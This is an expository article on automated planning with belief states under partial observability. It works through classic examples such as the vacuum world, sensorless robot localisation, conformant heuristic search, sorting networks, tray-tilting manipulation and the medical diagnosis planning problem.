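# Planning with belief states under partial observability

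## Knowing the state and knowing only a set of possible states

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance to reach a goal. A planner takes a goal and a model of some world, which describes what can be true in it and what each action changes, and computes a plan. In the oldest version of the problem, the agent that carries out the plan knows the exact state of the world when it starts and exactly what each action will do. Planning under partial observability drops the assumption that the agent knows the state. The agent sees only part of the world, or none of it, so several states may fit everything it has seen. One common approach is to plan over the agent's *belief state*, the set of all states it considers possible at a given moment.

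"Belief" means less here than it does in everyday speech. A belief state contains no guess and no degree of confidence, only the states that the agent cannot yet rule out. (A variant attaches a probability to each of them.)

The idea came from more than one field. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied how best to control a random process when information about its state is incomplete. Among planning researchers, Genesereth and Nourbakhsh (1993), in *Time-Saving Tips for Problem Solving with Incomplete Information*, looked for ways to make planning with incomplete information faster, since the planner has to consider many alternatives. Logicians had meanwhile developed a logic of knowledge, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi set out in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). In that logic, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds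 in every situation the agent considers possible. Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, took the term "belief state" from this logic and from the probabilistic models that grew out of control theory. They defined the planning version explicitly but did not claim that it was very new. Their definitions apply here unless another source is named.

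### An agent that knows the state

A *state* assigns a value to every variable that describes the world. The classical planning model has a finite set S of states. The agent starts in a state s₀ and must reach any state in a goal set G. In each state s, the agent can execute a set A(s) of actions, those whose *preconditions* (the facts an action requires) hold in s. Executing action a in s leads to exactly one state, f(a, s), where f is the transition function. Each action also has a positive cost, so that a planner can prefer plans with a lower total cost.

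A plan in this model is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action is executable in the state that the previous ones produced and the last action ends in G.

Lectures from UMass's *Beyond Classical Search* (2011) to MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2026) teach the subject with a toy problem called the vacuum world. In its smallest form, a cleaning robot moves between two squares, one to the left of the other. Three yes-or-no variables describe whether the robot is in the left square, whether the left square is dirty, and whether the right square is dirty, which gives eight states. The robot can move Left, move Right or Suck up the dirt beneath it. It can take any of these actions in every state, though moving Left in the left square changes nothing. The goal is for both squares to be clean. If the robot starts on the left with both squares dirty, and knows this,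 the plan is Suck, Right, Suck.

The robot carries out this plan without observing anything. The plan relies on what Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, call the omniscience assumption, which is that the agent knows the initial state with certainty, predicts the effects of its actions perfectly, and foresees every event it does not cause. Such an agent can calculate the outcome of any plan in advance, so a fixed sequence of actions is as good as any plan that reacts to what happens.

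A classical planning agent needs no observations to know the current state, because it knows the initial state and can track the effects of its actions. This is easy to confuse with *full observability*, in which an agent sees the entire state at every step. A fully observing agent's actions may still have outcomes it could not foresee, and it then needs a plan that reacts to what it sees.

### The same model for an agent that does not know the state

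When the starting state is unknown, almost every part of the classical model needs a new definition. Instead of s₀, the agent has an initial belief state b₀, the set of states it might start in. At any later time it has a belief state b, a subset of S, and b contains the true state as long as the model is correct.

Which actions can it take? The usual rule is strict:

A(b) = { a : a ∈ A(s) for every s ∈ b }

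An action is *applicable* in b when the agent could execute it in every state of b. If its preconditions fail in even one of those states, the action is excluded, because that state may be the real one. Bonet and Geffner used this rule, and *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) still uses it more than twenty years later. Some models are less cautious and let the agent try the action, treating a failed attempt as having no effect.

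When the agent performs an applicable action a, it works out where each of its possible states would lead and collects the results:

bₐ = { s′ : s′ = f(a, s) for some s ∈ b }

Planners call this step *progression*. If an action can have several outcomes, a function F(a, s) that gives the set of possible next states replaces f, and bₐ is the union of those sets over all s in b. Such an action can make the belief state larger, leaving the agent less certain of the current state. If an action has only one outcome in each state, the belief state never grows, and it shrinks whenever two states in b lead to the same next state.

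Next the agent looks. Some variables are *observation variables*, whose values the agent can see, and two states are *indistinguishable* if they agree on all of these. Rintanen (2002), in *Backward Plan Construction under Partial Observability*, builds his whole treatment on the consequence: observation variables cut the set of all states into separate classes, with every state in exactly one of them. Each *observation class* C contains all the states that look a certain way. To observe, in this model, is to learn which class contains the true state, and nothing finer than that. The agent keeps the states that both its prediction and its observation allow:

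b′ = bₐ ∩ C

An empty intersection would mean that the agent has seen something impossible under its model. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) therefore counts a sequence of actions and observations as possible only if every belief state along the way is nonempty.

The goal test is b ⊆ G, which means that every state the agent considers possible must be a goal state. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), which follows logicians in calling the members of a belief state "worlds", defines a formula as true in a belief state if it is true in all of them. This definition links belief states to the logic of knowledge: b ⊆ G means that the agent knows it has reached the goal, and A(b) contains the actions whose preconditions it knows to be satisfied. If neither a formula nor its negation is true in all the worlds, the agent does not know whether the formula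 is true.

Bonet and Geffner use the same idea for goals that concern only knowledge. Suppose the robot's task is to find out whether the right square is dirty. The goal is then any belief state in which the right square is dirty in every possible state or clean in every possible state. However, the robot could also reach this goal by cleaning the square, without ever learning whether it was dirty before. If the original condition matters, the modeller has to add a variable that starts with the same value as "the right square is dirty" and that no action can change, and state the goal in terms of this variable.

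### Two squares, eight states, four views

The vacuum robot's problem becomes partially observable when the robot can see only which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. The table numbers the states as in the lecture notes *Search with Nondeterminate Actions* and groups them by what the robot sees.

| What the robot sees | States in the observation class |
|---|---|
| left, dirty | 1 (both squares dirty), 3 (only the left dirty) |
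| left, clean | 5 (only the right dirty), 7 (both clean) |
| right, dirty | 2 (both dirty), 6 (only the right dirty) |
| right, clean | 4 (only the left dirty), 8 (both clean) |

Suppose the robot starts without knowing where it is or which squares are dirty, so its belief state contains all eight states. It then sees "left, dirty". That leaves {1, 3}, since the right square may or may not be dirty. Now it moves Right without cleaning. State 1 leads to state 2 and state 3 leads to state 4, so progression gives {2, 4}.

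Two observations are possible. If the robot sees "right, dirty", it intersects {2, 4} with {2, 6} and is left with {2}. If it sees "right, clean", it intersects {2, 4} with {4, 8} and is left with {4}. In both cases it now knows the entire state, although it has never seen more than one square at a time.

States 2 and 6 look alike. A robot just switched on in state 2 would see "right, dirty" and would have to treat both states as possible. The robot in the example sees the same thing but keeps only state 2, because it saw dirt on the left a moment ago and nothing has removed it since. Which states look alike depends on the sensors and stays the same throughout the problem, but which states are still possible depends on everything the agent has done and seen. Immediately after an observation, the belief state lies within a single observation class, meaning a set of states that look alike,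 but it may be much smaller than that class. Before the observation, it may span several classes, as {2, 4} does, and only then can the observation rule out states.

Boutilier and colleagues make a related distinction between the *system trajectory*, the true sequence of states and actions, and the *observable history*, the sequence of observations and actions available to the agent. The agent can base its choices only on the observable history, although an outside judge scores it on the system trajectory.

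However, the robot doesn't have to store that history. The update uses only the previous belief state, the action and the new observation, so the robot that holds {2} can forget how it got there. MIT's lecture includes a theorem that, for beliefs with probabilities, an agent that has its current belief can't improve its predictions by also knowing its earlier actions and observations. For plain sets, the same result follows directly from the formulas.

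The drawback of this convenience is the number of sets. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ states, and every subset of them is a candidate belief state, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) candidates, counting the empty set. Three variables give 8 states and 256 sets. Five variables give 32 states and 4,294,967,296 sets. With ten variables, a computer can list all 1,024 states instantly, but the number of sets has 309 digits.

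Observation reduces the number of possible belief states, sometimes by a great deal. In lecture slides, Rintanen counts 2ᵏ belief states for k states that look alike, or one fewer without the empty set. The vacuum world has four classes of two states that look alike, and each class has three non-empty subsets. A robot that observes after every action therefore always holds one of twelve belief states when it chooses its next move. It can reach all twelve, since it can hold any of the four pairs when it is first switched on and any of the eight single states after it has visited the other square.

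The same calculation covers full observability and no observability. If the robot could see all three variables, every class would contain a single state, every observation would identify the state, and there would be eight belief states to consider, one for each state. Planning over belief states would then be the same as planning over states. If the robot could see nothing, there would be a single class containing all eight states, the intersection bₐ ∩ C would remove nothing, and any of the 255 non-empty sets would be a candidate. Such an agent needs a *conformant plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state.

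Between these two cases, plans branch. The agent cannot predict what it will see, so at planning time one action may lead to several belief states, and the plan has to specify what to do in each. From {1, 3} the robot can Suck, which gives {5, 7}, then move Right, which gives {6, 8}, and then Suck again if it sees dirt and stop if it does not. This is a *conditional plan*. According to the lecture notes, its test is a test of the belief state ("is it {6}?"), since the robot has no other access to the state. Here the branch only saves an unnecessary Suck. Sucking on a clean floor does no harm, so the unbranched sequence Suck, Right, Suck would work as well.

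### A room in which the robot has to look

In a slightly different world, the agent needs the branch. Bertoli, Cimatti and Roveri (2001), in *Conditional Planning under Partial Observability as Heuristic-Symbolic Search in Belief Space*, describe a two-by-two grid of squares with an extra wall between the north-west and south-west squares. The robot can move north, south, east or west, but a move towards a wall is not executable. Four observation variables show whether there is a wall on each side of the robot. The robot starts in one of the two western squares, without knowing which, and the goal is the south-west square.

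In either western square, the robot senses walls to the north, south and west and an opening to the east, so b₀ contains both squares. Sensing again without moving won't tell them apart. The robot may already be at the goal, but it cannot stop because b₀ is not a subset of G.

The robot can go east from both squares, so that action is applicable. It takes the robot to one of the two eastern squares. The robot can go south from the north-east square, but a wall blocks the way from the south-east square, so going south is not applicable in the belief state that contains both. Here sensing does help, because only the north-east square has a wall to its north. If the robot senses that wall, it goes south and then west. Otherwise, it goes west. Either way it ends in the south-west square, so this is a *strong plan*, one that reaches the goal whatever the true state was.

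At the end, the robot faces the same three walls that it may have faced at the beginning. It cannot sense any difference between the goal and the square above it, so it has to rely on the route it took to know that it has arrived.

The same room shows a difficulty that arises with partial observability but not with full observability or none. If the robot knew it was in the north-west, the plan would be to go east, south, then west. If it knew it was in the south-west, the plan would be to do nothing. When the belief state contains both squares, these plans are of no use because the robot cannot tell which to follow. Rintanen states that with full observability, plans for two belief states B₁ and B₂ always yield a plan for their union, which is to look first and then follow the plan that fits. With partial observability, this works only if every state in B₁ differs from every state in B₂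 in at least one observation variable. The eastern squares meet this condition, but the western squares do not. A solution from the western pair exists, but a planner has to search for it as a new problem because it cannot simply put a branch in front of two solutions it already has. Rintanen notes that this fits the known complexity results, which show that the general problem is much harder than planning with full observability or with none.

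A plan that works from b also works from every subset of b, because it works from each state in b, so an agent never loses a solution by knowing more. Genesereth and Nourbakhsh based their pruning rules on this idea. When all that matters is reaching the goal, a planner can ignore one branch of its search if another offers at least as much information.

### What counts as an observation

The table omits a complication with the vacuum robot's dirt sensor. Observation variables are supposed to be state variables, but "the square I am in is dirty" is not one of the three that describe the vacuum world. It is true when either the robot is on the left and the left square is dirty, or the robot is on the right and the right square is dirty. Rintanen's remedy is to add an observable variable, *dirt-here*, and require it to be true in exactly those states. There are still only eight states, because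 the other three variables determine the value of the new one. However, the action descriptions change. Moving Right may now alter *dirt-here* although no dirt has moved, so the model of each action's effects has to include the requirement to keep the variable correct.

This technique works for any formula, so an agent can observe that a compound formula is true without observing which part makes it true. For instance, a robot might smell that there is dirt somewhere in the two squares. One added variable expresses this, and a robot that smells dirt is left with six of the eight states. Rintanen lists the formulas that the agent can observe and derives the possible readings from them. *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search* (2011) achieves the same result by attaching the possible readings directly to an action, each written as a formula. An action that observes two facts p and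 q has four readings, one for each combination of true and false.

What the agent sees may also depend on the action it has just taken. A doctor, for example, gets a test result after ordering a test but not after writing a prescription. Rintanen allows for this by giving each action its own division of the states into classes. An action that reveals nothing has a single class containing every state. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, distinguish ontic from epistemic actions. An *ontic* action changes the world and gives no feedback beyond what the agent could have foreseen, while an *epistemic* action, such as measuring a temperature or querying a database, changes only what the agent believes. They assume that any action splits into an ontic and an epistemic part. Updating the belief state after a purely ontic action requires only progression,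 and after a purely epistemic one only intersection.

A model must also specify which state an observation describes. In Bonet and Geffner's basic model, an observation describes the state after the action. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) uses the opposite convention, in which it describes the state before the action takes effect. The same reading can lead to different belief states under the two conventions. Suppose the robot knows only that it is in the left square, so that b is {1, 3, 5, 7}, and it moves Right and receives the reading "dirty". If the reading describes the state after the move, it concerns the right square, and the belief state becomes {2, 6}. The robot then knows that the right square is dirty but not whether the left one is. If the reading describes the state before the move, it concerns the left square. The robot must first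 discard the states that conflict with the reading, which leaves {1, 3}, and then apply the action, which gives {2, 4}. It then knows that the left square is dirty but not whether the right one is.

So far each state has produced exactly one observation after a given action. Bertoli and colleagues allow more than one. For every observation variable, state and preceding action, their model specifies whether the variable can read true, false or either. If it can read either, they call the variable *undefined* in that state. After a given action, each variable has a true-set and a false-set, which together cover all the states but may overlap. An agent that reads "true" intersects its belief state with the true-set, and one that reads "false" uses the false-set, so neither reading rules out a state in the overlap.

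They use this to model sensing that requires an action. In one version of their room, the robot must perform a special action to check for a wall to the east. The variable is defined only after that action, so its value carries no information at other times. The same method can represent an unreliable sensor. Suppose the vacuum robot's dirt sensor sometimes misses dirt in the right-hand square but never reports dirt where there is none. The reading may then be "dirty" or "clean" in state 2, but it is always "clean" in state 4. A robot with the belief state {2, 4} that reads "dirty" knows that it is in state 2. If it reads "clean", it could still be in either state.

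Rintanen's classes do not allow this directly, because a state cannot belong to two classes at once. A modeller can get the same result by making the sensor's reading a separate state variable, which each action sets to any of the values that the true situation permits, but this makes the set of states larger. The two formulations coincide when every variable is defined everywhere, because the true-sets and false-sets then no longer overlap, and intersecting them for all the observation variables produces exactly Rintanen's classes. The plans also branch differently. Bertoli and colleagues write plans that test one variable at a time ("if there is a wall to the north, then … else …"), whereas Rintanen's agent observes all the observation variables together and branches on their combined values.

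Both versions are in use. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues let a state be compatible with several observations, as does *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing*. MIT's course teaches a function that assigns one observation to each state, which amounts to Rintanen's partition. The more general version, which allows several observations per state, is the natural choice for a sensor that sometimes fails. It can express that the sensor may miss dirt, but not how often, so a robot that has read "clean" ten times in a row in the right square still has the belief state {2, 4}.

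## A robot without sensors

A robot that observes nothing can still learn where it is if it has a correct map and the room has walls. For example, a robot in a room with three rows of three squares can move one square west, north, east or south, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks it. It cannot feel whether it has moved. It may start in any square, and the plan West, West, North, North takes it to its goal, the north-west corner.

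| Move | Where the robot may be afterwards | Size of the belief state |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | anywhere | 9 |
| West | west or middle column | 6 |
| West | west column | 3 |
| North | top two squares of the west column | 2 |
| North | north-west corner | 1 |

The first move takes a robot from the east column to the middle column, or from the middle column to the west column. If the robot was already in the west column, it stays there. It can no longer be in the east column, which rules out three squares. The other moves work the same way.

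In the two-by-two room of Bertoli and colleagues, a move towards a wall was not executable. Under that rule the robot here could not move at all. Its belief state contains all nine squares, and each of the four moves is impossible from at least one of them, so no move is applicable.

Once the robot is in the corner, it can reach any other square by counting its moves. If the goal is the centre, it adds East and South, which makes a plan of six moves. A robot that starts in the centre leaves its goal and returns on the sixth move, because it cannot tell that it is already there.

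Rintanen's lecture slides *AI Planning* give a larger example, in which a robot without sensors is somewhere in a classroom and has to leave through the door. The plan is six moves west, seven north, one east and one north. The first thirteen moves bring the robot to the north-west corner wherever it started, and the last two take it through the door. The slides redraw the belief state after each move.

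### Why the walls help

The belief state shrinks because an action can lead from several states to the same one. In each row of the small room, for example, West takes the robot to the west square from either the middle or the west square. For the same reason, the robot knows its exact position once it is in the corner but cannot tell from this where it started.

The method fails without walls. Suppose the edges of the grid wrap around, so that a robot moving west out of the west column reappears in the east column of the same row. Each of the four moves then takes different squares to different squares, so no sequence of moves can reduce the number of squares the robot might be in. A robot that might be in any of nine squares might still be in any of the nine after a thousand moves. If it starts with two possible squares, it always has two, the same distance apart.

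Suppose every action is applicable in every state and has a single outcome there. Then the agent can always work out its state if and only if, for every pair of states, some sequence of actions brings both to the same state. If every pair can be merged this way, the agent can pick any two states in its belief state and carry out the sequence that merges them. Each of the other states leads to only one state, so the belief state loses at least one member. The agent can repeat this with two of the remaining states until only one is left. Conversely, a sequence that brings all states together also brings every pair together. The wrapped grid does not meet the condition, because no pair of its states ever merges.

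*Gaining Information Without Sensors* (LaValle, 2020) explains that an agent without sensors can get information from knowing which actions it has carried out and what effect they should have. One example is a ball in a tray with barriers glued to the bottom. Six tilts bring the ball to one chosen spot from any starting position, and LaValle finds them by tracking the set of places where the ball may be.

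An agent that relies on its model in this way needs the model to be right. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that a move west may leave it where it was, even in the middle of the room. Each state is then one of its own possible successors, so b is always contained in bₐ and the belief state never gets smaller. After a hundred moves west, the robot is almost certainly at the west wall, but all nine squares are still in its belief state.

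### Planning as a search for a path

Bonet and Geffner credit Smith and Weld (1998) with the term *conformant planning* for planning without sensor feedback. The problem is to find a path through a graph whose nodes are belief states. For every action a applicable in a belief state b, an arrow leads from b to bₐ. A conformant plan is the list of actions along a path from b₀ to any belief state inside G.

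Since the agent observes nothing, each action leads from a belief state b to only one successor. According to MIT's lecture, this holds even when an action has several possible outcomes, because progression collects them all into a single set. A planner can therefore use the same search algorithms as in classical planning, with belief states in place of states, although the problem is far harder in the worst case.

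The graph often contains only a small fraction of the possible sets. Nine squares have 511 non-empty subsets, but only 36 of them can be belief states of the robot in the small room, because its possible positions always form a rectangle and a three-by-three grid contains 36 rectangles. In a room of 20 by 20 squares, the number of subsets has 121 digits, but there are only 44,100 rectangles, few enough for a computer to search without guidance. Breadth-first search generates every belief state one action away from b₀, then every one two actions away, and so on. Bonet and Geffner found that this worked quite well on many of the examples then in use, partly because a planner can generate each belief state quickly.

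For larger problems a planner needs a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining cost that tells it which belief states to try first. Bonet and Geffner take theirs from an easier problem, in which the agent sees the state at every step. Let V(s) be the lowest cost at which such an agent can be sure of reaching the goal from s. V(s) is 0 if s is a goal state. Otherwise

V(s) = min over a ∈ A(s) of [ c(a) + max over s′ ∈ F(a, s) of V(s′) ]

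where c(a) is the cost of action a and F(a, s) is the set of states it may lead to. The planner computes V once for every state before the search begins. The heuristic is the largest of these values in the belief state:

h(b) = max over s ∈ b of V(s)

In the small room, with the corner as the goal and a cost of 1 per move, the farthest starting square is the south-east corner, four moves away. So h(b₀) is 4, the same as the length of the plan. With the centre as the goal, the farthest squares are the corners, two moves away, so h(b₀) is 2. The shortest conformant plan takes six moves, because h(b₀) leaves out the extra moves needed when the robot doesn't know where it is.

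The estimate can be too low but never too high. Bonet and Geffner say this is simple to show but do not give the proof. The idea is that an agent that can see could always copy the plan of an agent that cannot, so its best plan is never worse.

If a₁, …, aₖ is a conformant plan from b with total cost C, then V(s) ≤ C for every s in b. The proof is by induction on k. If the plan is empty, b lies inside G, so V(s) and C are both 0. Otherwise, a₁ is applicable in b, so the seeing agent can execute it in s. Every possible successor s′ is in the next belief state, from which a₂, …, aₖ is a conformant plan with cost C − c(a₁). By the induction hypothesis, V(s′) ≤ C − c(a₁) for every such s′. By definition, V(s) is at most c(a₁) plus the largest of these values, so V(s) ≤ C. Since h(b) is the largest V(s) over the states in b, h(b) ≤ C. This holds for every conformant plan from b, so h(b) is at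 most the cost of the cheapest one.

At each step, the search algorithm, A*, continues from the belief state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first plan A* returns has the lowest possible cost.

Rintanen's slides contain the same bound in another form. Each round collects the states from which an agent that can see the current state is sure to reach the goal, first within one action, then within two, and so on. The bound is the number of rounds it takes to cover every state in b. A cruder guide, also in the slides, is to prefer actions that make the belief state smaller. The size of the belief state can overestimate the number of actions needed, as in the small room, which starts with nine possible squares but needs only four moves.

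### Rooms, bombs and sorting

Bonet and Geffner tested the heuristic by running A* with h and then with an estimate of 0 throughout, which makes the search blind. These are some of their running times in seconds, on a computer from around 2000.

| Problem | States | Actions in the plan | With the heuristic | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room of 20 × 20 squares | 400 | 38 | 0.386 | 53.851 |
| Cube of 8 × 8 × 8 cells | 512 | 21 | 0.450 | 66.539 |
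| Cube of 9 × 9 × 9 cells | 729 | 24 | 0.654 | no plan |
| Bomb in the toilet, 10 packages | 40 | 19 | 0.796 | 0.765 |
| Sorting 6 items | 720 | 12 | 119.544 | 164.482 |

"No plan" means the planner ran out of memory or passed the two-hour limit. The first three problems are larger versions of the room above, with a corner as the goal, and they suit the heuristic well. In the 20 × 20 room, the farthest square is 38 moves from the corner, and the shortest conformant plan also has 38 moves. Every useful move lowers the estimate by one, so A* can go almost straight to the goal.

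In the *bomb in the toilet* problem, one of several packages contains a bomb, and the agent cannot tell which. It can disarm the bomb by dunking the package in a toilet. In the version in the table, dunking a package clogs the toilet, and the agent has to flush before it can dunk the next. The plan for ten packages is to dunk them all, flushing after each one but the last, which takes ten dunks and nine flushes.

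With two packages, the initial belief state contains two states, "armed bomb in package 1" and "armed bomb in package 2". Dunking package 1 disarms the bomb in the first state and does nothing to it in the second. After a flush, dunking package 2 disarms it in the second. The belief state still contains two states, but both are now goal states, so the plan has succeeded. The agent knows that the bomb is harmless but doesn't know which package it was in. A conformant plan has to bring all possible states inside G, but it doesn't need to reduce their number the way the plan for the room did.

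The heuristic is useless here because an agent that could see the bomb would dunk only the right package. V is 1 in any state with an armed bomb and a clear toilet, and 2 if the toilet needs a flush first. The estimate therefore alternates between 1 and 2 as long as any package might hold an armed bomb, however many packages remain. The two running times in the table are almost the same.

*Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search* explains that taking the largest value assumes the possible states "positively interact", meaning that actions taken for one state also help with the others. A step west helps a lost robot from almost anywhere, but a dunk helps only if the bomb is in that package, so adding up the values makes more sense for packages. With ten packages and a toilet that never clogs, the sum is 10, which matches the ten dunks in the plan, while the maximum is 1. In the three-by-three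 room, the sum is 18 for a plan of four moves. Neither formula is right for both problems, and because the sum can overestimate, A* is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal plan when it uses the sum.

The agent may also not know whether the toilets are clogged at the start. With seven packages and two toilets, the plan has 12 actions if the agent knows that both toilets are clear, and 14 if it does not. The two extra actions are flushes, each of which merges the states in which a toilet was clogged with those in which it was clear, just as a wall merges the robot's possible positions.

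A *sorting network* sorts a list using a single operation, which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The sequence of position pairs is fixed in advance and must work for every possible input. Bonet and Geffner treat this sequence as a conformant plan. The states are the possible orders of the items, b₀ contains all of them, and the goal is the sorted order. The comparison is part of the action, and the agent never learns its result.

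Three items have six possible orders. Comparing positions 1 and 2 leaves the three orders in which the first item is smaller than the second. Comparing positions 2 and 3 then leaves two orders, and comparing 1 and 2 again leaves only the sorted one. Six items have 720 possible orders. A comparison can merge orders only in pairs, so it can at most halve the belief state, and a network that sorts six items therefore needs at least ten comparisons. The planner found the shortest such network, which has twelve.

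Here the heuristic saved about a quarter of the time. An agent that can see the items needs at most five swaps to sort six of them, since each swap can put one item in its final place and the fifth places the last two. So h(b₀) is 5, although the plan has twelve actions. With seven items and 5,040 states, the planner failed both with and without the heuristic. Bonet and Geffner warn that parts of their method slow down as the number of states grows, and that with enough states it cannot start.

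### Tilting a tray

Long before these experiments, roboticists had removed uncertainty about a physical object's orientation without sensing it. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, attached a tray to an industrial robot arm and dropped a flat object into the tray in a random orientation, which the robot had no sensor to detect. When the robot tilts the tray, the object slides into walls, along them and into corners, and objects that began in different orientations sometimes end up in the same one. The planner used a simple model of sliding to search for a sequence of tilts that would leave only one possible orientation. Such a sequence exists for some objects. Erdmann and Mason ran the resulting programs on the robot and reported that they sometimes worked.

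Their plan for one of the objects, an L-shaped wrench called an Allen key, had five tilts. LaValle writes in *Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2020) that the wrench ends in the same orientation regardless of how it lay at first. The survey *Interactive Perception* (2016) calls this the first demonstration of its kind and suggests that one can regard the state as perceived after the tilts.

Erdmann and Mason observe that mechanical decisions replace questions about the environment. A robot with a camera would look at the key and choose a movement to suit its position. In the tray, the same tilt affects keys differently depending on where they are, so the contact between the key and the wall determines how the key moves. The compare-and-swap operation in a sorting network works the same way.

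Merging is so common that random tilts often work, at least when the object's position and orientation are measured coarsely, so planning mainly saves time. In *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018) simulated 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, running each from 10,000 starting positions of an Allen key. They divided the possible positions and orientations into 64 cells. For each of 29 sequences, all 10,000 runs ended in the same cell. The quickest sequence needed eight tilts, three more than Erdmann and Mason's plan.

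*Model-free Sensorless Manipulation* (Mannam, 2019) explains this with an idealised version that has 40 stable states of the key and exactly one outcome for each tilt, so starting positions that have merged never separate again. Mannam and colleagues think some sequences failed because certain pairs of positions merge only after a particular short series of tilts, which may take a long time to come up by chance.

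The plans were less reliable with uneven friction and in a real tray. When the simulated friction varied a little across the floor of the tray, the quickest sequence still brought the key to a single cell on 10 of 13 trays. With moderate or strong variation, it did so on none of seven, because uneven friction can turn the key as it slides and separate positions that had merged. In 500 trials with a real key in an aluminium tray, the spread of final positions shrank, but it was noisy and stayed larger than in simulation, and the metal wore down as the trials went on. Before each trial, the robot shook the tray hard to randomise the key's position. The key bounced off the same walls that would later line it up, which amplified small differences in its position.

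## A diagnosis: testing before treating

An agent can do without observations when unnecessary actions are harmless. Dunking a package that contains no bomb only wastes a step, as does walking into a wall. But in the *medical problem*, a patient has one of several diseases, and each disease has a drug that cures it but kills a patient with any other disease. The problem comes from *Extending Graphplan to Handle Uncertainty & Sensing Actions* (Weld, Anderson and Smith, 1998). The paper's planner, SGP, distinguishes actions that find out whether a fact is true from actions that change whether it is true.

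One version has three diseases and two tests. Test 1 shows whether the patient has disease 1, and test 2 does the same for disease 2. There is no test for disease 3. The tests are always accurate and don't change the disease. Until the doctor gives a drug, the disease number alone identifies the state, so the initial belief state is {1, 2, 3}.

No conformant plan can cure this patient. A fixed sequence has to give some drug first, and whichever drug that is, it kills the patient in two of the three states. (The doctor here is physically able to give any drug at any time. Whether a dangerous action should count as applicable is a separate question.)

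A conditional plan succeeds. The doctor does test 1 and gives drug 1 if the result is positive. If it is negative, the doctor does test 2, then gives drug 2 after a positive result and drug 3 after a negative one.

| Disease | Belief state before each action | Actions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3}, {1} | test 1, drug 1 | 2 |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3}, {2} | test 1, test 2, drug 2 | 3 |
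| 3 | {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3}, {3} | test 1, test 2, drug 3 | 3 |

The plan takes at most three steps. If the diseases are equally likely, it takes (2 + 3 + 3) / 3 ≈ 2.67 steps on average. Starting with test 2 gives the same worst case. If diseases 1 and 2 have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average is 3 − p₁ steps when starting with test 1 and 3 − p₂ when starting with test 2, so the doctor should begin by testing for the more common of the two.

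Giving drug 2 straight away is not a solution, even if it would cure a patient who has disease 2, because the doctor cannot know that it will work. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, requires the agent to know at the outset that the plan will lead to the goal. He also examines plans with redundant or missing sensing actions. In the medical plan, repeating test 1 would waste a step. Leaving out test 2 would be worse, because the doctor could not then follow the instruction "if the patient has disease 2, give drug 2".

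### Two plans that do not make one

For each of the belief states {2} and {3}, giving the matching drug is a one-step plan. This would also work for {2, 3} if the doctor could see which disease the patient has, but a doctor who cannot see it has no one-step plan for {2, 3}. Without test 2, {2, 3} would have no plan at all, even though {2} and {3} each have one.

The robot in the two-by-two room had the same difficulty with its two western squares and resolved it by moving somewhere with more informative walls, whereas the doctor can resolve it by testing. To express this with observation classes, we have to include the test results in each state as well as the disease, as in Rintanen's version of the problem. Before test 2, the states "disease 2, no result yet" and "disease 3, no result yet" look the same and belong to one class. Afterwards, the possible states are "disease 2, positive" and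 "disease 3, negative", which belong to different classes. The disease has not changed, but the two plans can now be combined because the doctor can see which one to follow.

### Merging belief states class by class

Rintanen's planner searches for such plans backwards from the goal. According to his lecture slides, a forward planner that branches on every observation soon has a plan of astronomical size, while one that does not branch may fail to find a plan, and trying every way of branching is not feasible.

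The planner works backwards using two kinds of step. In the first, it takes a belief state that already has a plan, picks an action, and collects all the states from which that action is certain to lead into the belief state. In the second, it merges belief states that already have plans. With full observability, it could take their union. For the general case, Rintanen defines a *combination operation*, written B₁ ⊗ B₂, which handles each observation class separately.

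In each class C, the planner compares B₁ ∩ C with B₂ ∩ C. If one contains the other, it keeps the larger. Otherwise, it has to keep one and drop the other, because the agent can't tell the states in C apart and must follow the same plan in all of them. Each combination of choices produces one combined belief state, so n classes that require a choice produce 2ⁿ of them.

Rintanen's example has eight classes, C₁ to C₈. In six of them, one part contains the other, and the planner can safely keep the larger part. Call the states that it keeps from these six classes K. In C₄ and C₅, neither part contains the other, so there are four results:

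K ∪ (B₁ ∩ C₄) ∪ (B₁ ∩ C₅)

K ∪ (B₁ ∩ C₄) ∪ (B₂ ∩ C₅)

K ∪ (B₂ ∩ C₄) ∪ (B₁ ∩ C₅)

K ∪ (B₂ ∩ C₄) ∪ (B₂ ∩ C₅)

An agent that starts in the second of these observes first. If it sees C₄, it follows the plan for B₁, and if it sees C₅, it follows the plan for B₂. In any other class, it follows the plan whose part of that class was larger. A belief state that includes both parts of C₄ may still have a solution, but the agent would need to take another action first, as the doctor does by running a test.

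With full observability, no class is problematic, and combining B₁ with B₂ gives their ordinary union. With no observability, it gives back B₁ and B₂ separately. In between, the number of combinations can become very large.

The three-disease problem is small enough to work backwards by hand. Suppose the doctor can also see whether the patient has been cured. One step before the goal, each drug has its own belief state, which contains the patients with the matching disease, whatever their test results. To combine these three belief states, the planner must choose one drug for each set of results. Only one disease is possible when both results are available or after a single positive result. With no results, three diseases are possible. With one negative result and the other test still to do, two are possible, and either test may be the negative one. Multiplying the choices gives 3 × 2 × 2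 = 12 combined belief states.

All twelve include every patient with both results. Going back one step, test 2 therefore handles {2, 3} after a negative test 1. Adding the patients who tested positive for disease 1 covers both outcomes of test 1, and going back through test 1 gives {1, 2, 3}, the initial belief state. The planner can now read the plan forward from its first step.

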